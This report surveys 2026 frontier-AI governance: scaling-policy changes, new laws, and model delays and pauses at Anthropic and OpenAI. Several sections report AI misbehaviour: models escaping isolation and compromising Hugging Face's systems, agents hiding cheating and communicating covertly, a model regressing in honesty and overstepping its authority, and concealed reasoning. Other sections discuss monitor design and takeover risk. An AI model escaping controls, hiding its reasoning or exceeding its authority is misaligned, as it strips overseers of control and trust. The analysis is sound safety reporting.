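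Anthropic had already adjusted details under the old policy. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months so that testers wouldn't have to rush. In May 2025 it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. It argued that criminals were more likely to misuse a model through a jailbreak than to steal one with an employee's help. Both changes had reasonable explanations, but they show how a developer can loosen a condition at about the time the developer has to meet it.

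Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. This version replaced the promise to stop whenever safeguards fell short with the conditional promises above, public goals for safety work and the Risk Reports. The goals are "not hard commitments", though the company says it will openly grade its progress towards them.

Anthropic's stated reason is a *collective action problem*, in which each party would do best if all acted together but may do worse by acting alone. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace for everyone. The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models and influence policy. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

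*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, adds that the pledge was never as firm as many people thought. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. On this view, version 3.0 is a more honest account of what the company would do.

Critics answer that a promise to stop matters most when a company stands to lose by stopping, and that it hardly needs one when it is far ahead or when other developers are being careful too. They can add that Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, when billions of dollars may depend on the answer. The old pledge also gave employees, journalists and legislators a clear standard for judging the company. A Risk Report hundreds of pages long, which weighs risks against benefits, makes it much harder to say that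 the company has broken its word.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones, and for training than for release. A developer that stops training for a year may well fall behind and lose its influence. But a developer that delays a finished model for five weeks to complete its filters can continue its research, and mainly loses sales. The old pledge covered both training and release, and Anthropic could have loosened its promise about training while keeping a firm one about release.

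Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and the current version says the company "would strongly consider" doing so, but neither statement requires a pause. A developer can still choose to pause work, as OpenAI did in August and September, but the choice depends on what its leadership thinks at the time.

### What the law requires

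A law could solve part of the problem by applying the same condition to every developer. According to GovAI, frameworks like Anthropic's have already been a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Most of these laws adopted the framework documents but not the power to stop a release.

| Rule | Applies from | What it asks for around a release | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
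| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Risk assessment, safeguards and documents for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, although no approval is needed in advance |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published framework, and a report on each new model | Only through the developer's own rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Only through the developer's own rules |
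| Illinois's audit requirement | 2028 | Audits | Not by itself |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No; it is voluntary |

The EU AI Act comes closest to setting a condition on release. Developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly those trained with the most computing power, must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Developers don't need a licence to release these models, but the European Commission can ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

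The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter promise to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if it stays within that level. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. This is a real condition on release, but the developer sets the level and is the first to judge whether the model meets it, so any delay imposed from outside would probably come after people had begun to use the model.

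SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Neither document needs state approval. But because developers must follow their frameworks, a company's own promise can become legally binding. If its framework rules out releasing a model without certain safeguards, doing so can lead to a fine of up to $1 million. The developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

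The fine is small compared with the cost of delay, which was $50 million for one week in the earlier example. A company that compared only these two amounts would release the model and pay the fine, though it might still worry about its reputation and later lawsuits.

Companies can also choose which promises become legally binding. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover the Californian and European rules. OpenAI says that its older *Preparedness Framework* includes practices beyond what the law requires, but the legal document is wider in some respects. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three areas in the older framework.

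The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company's own framework allowed the release. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops this ban and follows California's approach, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The ban would have been hard to apply because someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, but without it the law mainly requires developers to produce documents.

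Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, address a different weakness: outsiders have to take a developer's word for what it did. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it described and whether it finished them before releasing the model. But an audit after a launch can only influence later launches, and at the present pace a developer could release and replace several models between yearly audits.

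On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nobody can enforce it in court. The controls and auditors it calls for might uncover problems, but it doesn't require models to pass a test before release. An informal government request can have more effect, as when OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 in response to one.

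The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is still only a plan, so no release depends on it yet. All three frameworks lack an agreed standard for how much evidence is enough, and a body like this could help with that. Anthropic recommends in its policy that outside bodies eventually decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is adequate. Until governments set up such a body, it suggests that auditors and standards organisations take on this role by voluntary agreement.

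OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI called on the leading developers to agree on common thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that careful companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI suggests judging how close a model is to a threshold by its *perplexity*, which measures how well it predicts text, together with other tests. As the first safeguard, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its model's behaviour well enough.

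Shared thresholds would address Anthropic's main reason for giving up its pledge, since no developer would have to stop alone. They would work only if every serious competitor took part, including those outside the United States, and if someone had the authority to stop a company that crossed a threshold without the required evidence.

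## Delaying, withholding and pausing models

Almost every time an AI developer held back a model in 2026, the decision was its own. News reports use "delay", "pause" and "halt" more or less interchangeably for these decisions, but they cover four different acts:

1. *Delaying a release*: the developer still plans to release the model, but later than it otherwise would have.
2. *Restricting access*: some people can use the model and others can't.
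3. *Withholding a finished model*: the developer decides not to release that version.
4. *Pausing training*: the developer stops building or improving a model for a time, or starts later than planned.

A developer that pauses training can keep selling its finished models, and one that withholds a model can keep using it internally. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) said in its headline that Anthropic had halted its next model, but Anthropic had actually postponed the start of a training run.

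In February 2025, Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for safety tests. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that shortly before the launch, the company's safety staff warned that people might use the model to make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he told the safety staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

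### Restricted access: Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but called it too dangerous for the public and restricted access to it. An unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the hold lasted about four months, from February to June, and that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead because of it. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with cautious safeguards.

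Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 after its launch, probably because of a government order rather than a fault in the model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports that in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Fable 5 was almost certainly one of them. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities can obey such an order only by blocking everyone, which may explain why Anthropic suspended the model.

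The length of the suspension is unclear. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them, so outsiders couldn't tell what safeguard would have satisfied the department. Developers at least know what they have to fix when a threshold is written down.

### OpenAI in August: a pause and a delay

Right after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused frontier-model jobs in its research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It checked each job before letting it resume.

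On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced a pause on all internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, it disclosed a wider pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it extended its monitoring and attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still waiting in September.

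OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But in its statement of 18 August, OpenAI named both the break-in and Astra's test results as developments that made the work urgent. Both probably contributed. Fortune says the two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

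Astra's first customers got access 27 days after the warning of 7 August, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of those days were a delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the launch timing was already unclear. The delay ended when OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still reserved the model's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

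### OpenAI in September: another pause and a withheld model

On 20 September a research model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. This halt followed an actual breach, whereas OpenAI's action in August was based partly on test scores that raised concerns about what a model might do.

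The September pause hardly shows in OpenAI's release dates, so those dates alone are a poor guide to how cautious the company was. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days after the incident and GPT-6.1 Sol a week after that, presumably because it had already trained them.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had regressed in honesty and in staying within the authority it was given. This is a bad combination in an agent because a user can catch it overstepping if it reports truthfully what it did, but may otherwise find out only from the damage.

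In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol with a warning that it was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond users' requests. Either the company had become stricter by September or GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse.

OpenAI still hoped to post-train GPT-6.1 Astra's base model again. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, but it isn't clear whether it came from that base. A post-trained version is more like disposable code than a base model is, because the developer can discard a bad version and try again without repeating months of pre-training.

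### What Amodei announced on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted more time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of dozens it had moved earlier, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

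Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write. Attackers can then no longer reach Anthropic by tampering with those suppliers' programs. But the new code lacks the years of use that, as Ayende argues, give people confidence in old code. Anthropic has to check the new code especially carefully because its purpose is to improve security.

Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

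Reports differ on which models the essay's pause in general release covers. Business Today writes that Anthropic has delayed "some" frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse, and Tech Trenches also describes a hold on some newer models. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, without limiting it to some of them. The narrower reading is safer, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier and neither account says that it withdrew them. On either reading, the release delay is separate from the pause in training and has no fixed end.

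Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before letting its own researchers use it to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work can begin as soon as the company clears the model for internal use. Amodei wants the delay to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their more capable successors. He says today's models can't yet manage full recursive self-improvement, which would need no human involvement.

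He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would have a much larger effect than a 14-day wait. Anthropic's recent Opus models came out 57 and 60 days apart. At that pace, with a 14-day wait, a model could help with research for more than six weeks before its successor came out. With a 90-day wait, the successor would come out before the older model could start helping, so each generation could contribute only to the one after next.

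### The length of each hold

The table compares each hold with the developer's usual gap between releases of its larger models. Anthropic's usual gap was 46 days in the first half of 2026 and about 36 days from July to November. The usual gap for OpenAI's top general models was about 65 days.

| Case | Act | Length | Usual gap | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricting access | About 4 months, counted from February | 46 days | Anthropic ended the hold in June |
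| Claude Fable 5 | Restricting access | Unclear | 46 days | Unclear |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August | Pausing training | 14 days; longer for the largest run | 65 days | Stricter isolation and monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra | Delaying a release | At most 27 days after the warning | 65 days | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Pausing training | 11 days | 65 days | OpenAI resumed work after strengthening its safeguards |
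| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withholding | Never released | 65 days | Nothing; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| Anthropic's next model | Pausing training | At least 42 days | 36 days | Due to end in January |
| Some new Anthropic models | Delaying a release | Open | 36 days | Will end when misuse detection improves |
| New Anthropic models in AI research | Restricting access | 14 days each | 36 days | Ends automatically |

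OpenAI's August pause lasted about a fifth of its usual gap between releases, and its September pause lasted about a sixth. The hold on Mythos lasted more than twice Anthropic's usual gap, and the delay to Anthropic's next model will last slightly more than one gap.

Pre-training delays affect releases only months later, and a developer can release variants of its existing models in the meantime. A six-week delay in November could therefore leave the number of launches that winter unchanged. The delay would affect releases later in 2027, when the model that starts training in January is ready, though Anthropic might recover some of the time by training faster.

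### Why control moved from the release date into training

Safety frameworks first focused on release because customers seemed likely to cause most of the harm. The Hugging Face incident showed that waiting until release was too late for some models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced its models' safeguards to test the full extent of their cyber abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, the agents also communicated covertly and hid their cheating.

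OpenAI later tested its safeguards for released products against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. So the company had suitable protections, but had applied them to customers' use of the model. It couldn't leave all of them on during the test, because a developer learns little about how well a model can attack if the model refuses to try. A developer that removes safeguards for a test has to compensate with stronger isolation and monitoring.

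How much isolation can achieve depends on why the models behaved as they did. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, blames training. He argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. If Christiano is right, better isolation would contain the tendency but not remove it, and developers would also have to change how they train models.

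OpenAI is trying to do both. Before the incident, its monitoring did not cover every test and training run in which models used tools. From August, it required monitoring for all such runs with its more capable models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The activity could therefore continue for about an hour, which is a long time for software that attacks other systems.

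In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and how to investigate misbehaviour. The company concedes that such rigour is hard to achieve with AI because models develop new and unexpected behaviour as they become more capable.

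Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI gives an idea of what a safety case has to establish. As Zvi reports, Apollo will assess four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers:

1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model planned it, monitors could detect the reasoning.

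The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if monitors can't recognise an attempt. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, people inside the leading companies told Axios that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check how common this is.

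On 18 November, OpenAI set out how it now controls a model at three stages:

| Stage | Main danger | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Research, including training and tests | The model gets out of its test environment | Isolation from the live internet and an automatic stop if monitoring finds that a model has reached it |
| Internal deployment | An employee gives the model wide access and it misuses it | Tests of alignment first, then close monitoring |
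| External deployment | Customers misuse the model, or it acts against their wishes | Protections that work across very many users |

Isolation is the main safeguard in the research stage, but it can't be once employees want the model to read their messages and change their code. From then on, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitors that check for events such as data leaving the company.

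日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that staff can now stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI built this control into the systems that run the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to detect a problem, so a faster switch saves little time if monitoring takes half an hour to raise an alarm.

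Checking a model during training delays its release, but the developer can still change the training if it finds a problem halfway through. A developer that finds the same problem a week before launch has already paid for the model and has to patch it, withhold it or release it with a warning.

### Whether hurried or AI-written code was to blame

Breakthrough Journal notes that reports of alarming behaviour by agents tend to prompt "debunkings" that blame poor programming, careless security or both. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, however, California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of putting growth and "rapid model development" ahead of safety. The state's lawsuit against the company cites 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, as showing a "loss of control".

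This is one side's accusation in a lawsuit, and it concerns how fast OpenAI develops models, not how anyone wrote the code around them. OpenAI's statements describe gaps in isolation and monitoring but don't attribute them to hurried or AI-written code. None of these accounts establishes a link between the incidents and generating code quickly and throwing it away.

Finding AI-written code at the site of a fault wouldn't show that using AI caused the fault. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. At that rate, AI would have written about eight in every ten faulty lines even if its code were as good as people's. An investigator would need to show that AI-written controls fail more often than human-written ones, or that somebody skipped a check to save time.

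### The case for slowing down

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes "pacing" as deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities to allow time for precautions. Amodei called for pacing in his essay of 12 September. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, he warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with him.

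The best evidence that the pace is rising comes from METR, which examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own use of AI. If the effects of AI and other factors simply add together, the pace without AI's help would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level.

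This is stronger evidence than a company's rating of its own work, and it gives some support to the view that AI has begun to speed up AI research. But METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative. Tech Trenches adds that a product can get worse even as performance on well-specified tasks improves, and its author reports avoiding Anthropic's newest models for most of the year.

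Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, they argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Alignment would then not be enough, and society would have to decide how far AI may surpass people.

Christiano wants to slow down now partly so that developers and governments have the security and institutions to slow down more later. He thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50%. This is one expert's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against.

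### Objections and the charge of self-interest

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security. On this view, each company can judge its models case by case. That works for faults that mainly affect a company's own customers, but it leaves other people exposed to the models of whichever company has the worst judgment.

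President Trump vowed in September never to stifle AI and said that the United States would not slow down. But his administration has asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. It seems to object to a general slowdown or to binding rules, but it has been willing to intervene over particular models.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to giving a regulator the power to stop a model. According to Freedom Bunker, he calls the plan "Skynet with a press office". He argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from newcomers.

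Tech Trenches makes the most detailed charge of self-interest. Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors. The shares began trading on 19 November, and 11 days later the delay was presented as an example of responsibility. The share price was up about 7% that morning and 15.9% by the close, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

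A leaked draft bill is more damaging to Anthropic than the timing. Tech Trenches recounts that in October the company was promoting the bill, under which only the Commerce Department could go to court to stop a model. The department would have had to show an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules. In November, Amodei called for much broader powers and for leaving states free to go further. Anthropic may have changed its mind after criticism, or it may ask for more in public than it does in private.

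Tech Trenches acknowledges that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Neither the timing nor the draft shows that the delay was made up. A proposal can also be right even if the company making it profits. The charge is a good reason not to let Anthropic decide alone how strict the rules should be, but it doesn't refute the argument about the speed of AI research.

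### The problem of acting alone

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. This delayed the race by only about three months, until OpenAI started it by launching ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

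Competitors kept releasing models in 2026 too, with Google releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI says it paused training even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other companies kept comparable standards. Scientific American reports that in June Anthropic suggested a worldwide arrangement for slowing or pausing development. The proposed arrangement, loosely modelled on arms-control treaties, would need the leading developers to take part.

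Acting alone works better for some of these measures than for others. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it removed the danger of its customers using that model, whatever its rivals did. A pause to repair a leaky training environment also works regardless of what rivals do, because the danger comes from the developer's own models. A single developer is less able to slow the whole field to give society time, because its rivals can carry on.

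An agreement also needs a way to check that everyone is keeping it. OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, but its chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code.

Amodei rejects a complete stop for three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks developers can build it safely. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Such a pause would remove only the first reason. Someone who accepts the other two would still oppose it, so the disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is, not only about who can be trusted to stop.

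Trust also matters for shorter pauses. Nobody outside Anthropic saw its original training date, and the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to begin. Evaluators working inside the companies could check claims about pauses. METR is due to study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which should let it see whether work stops when OpenAI says it does. Zvi points out that this first round of assessments falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.
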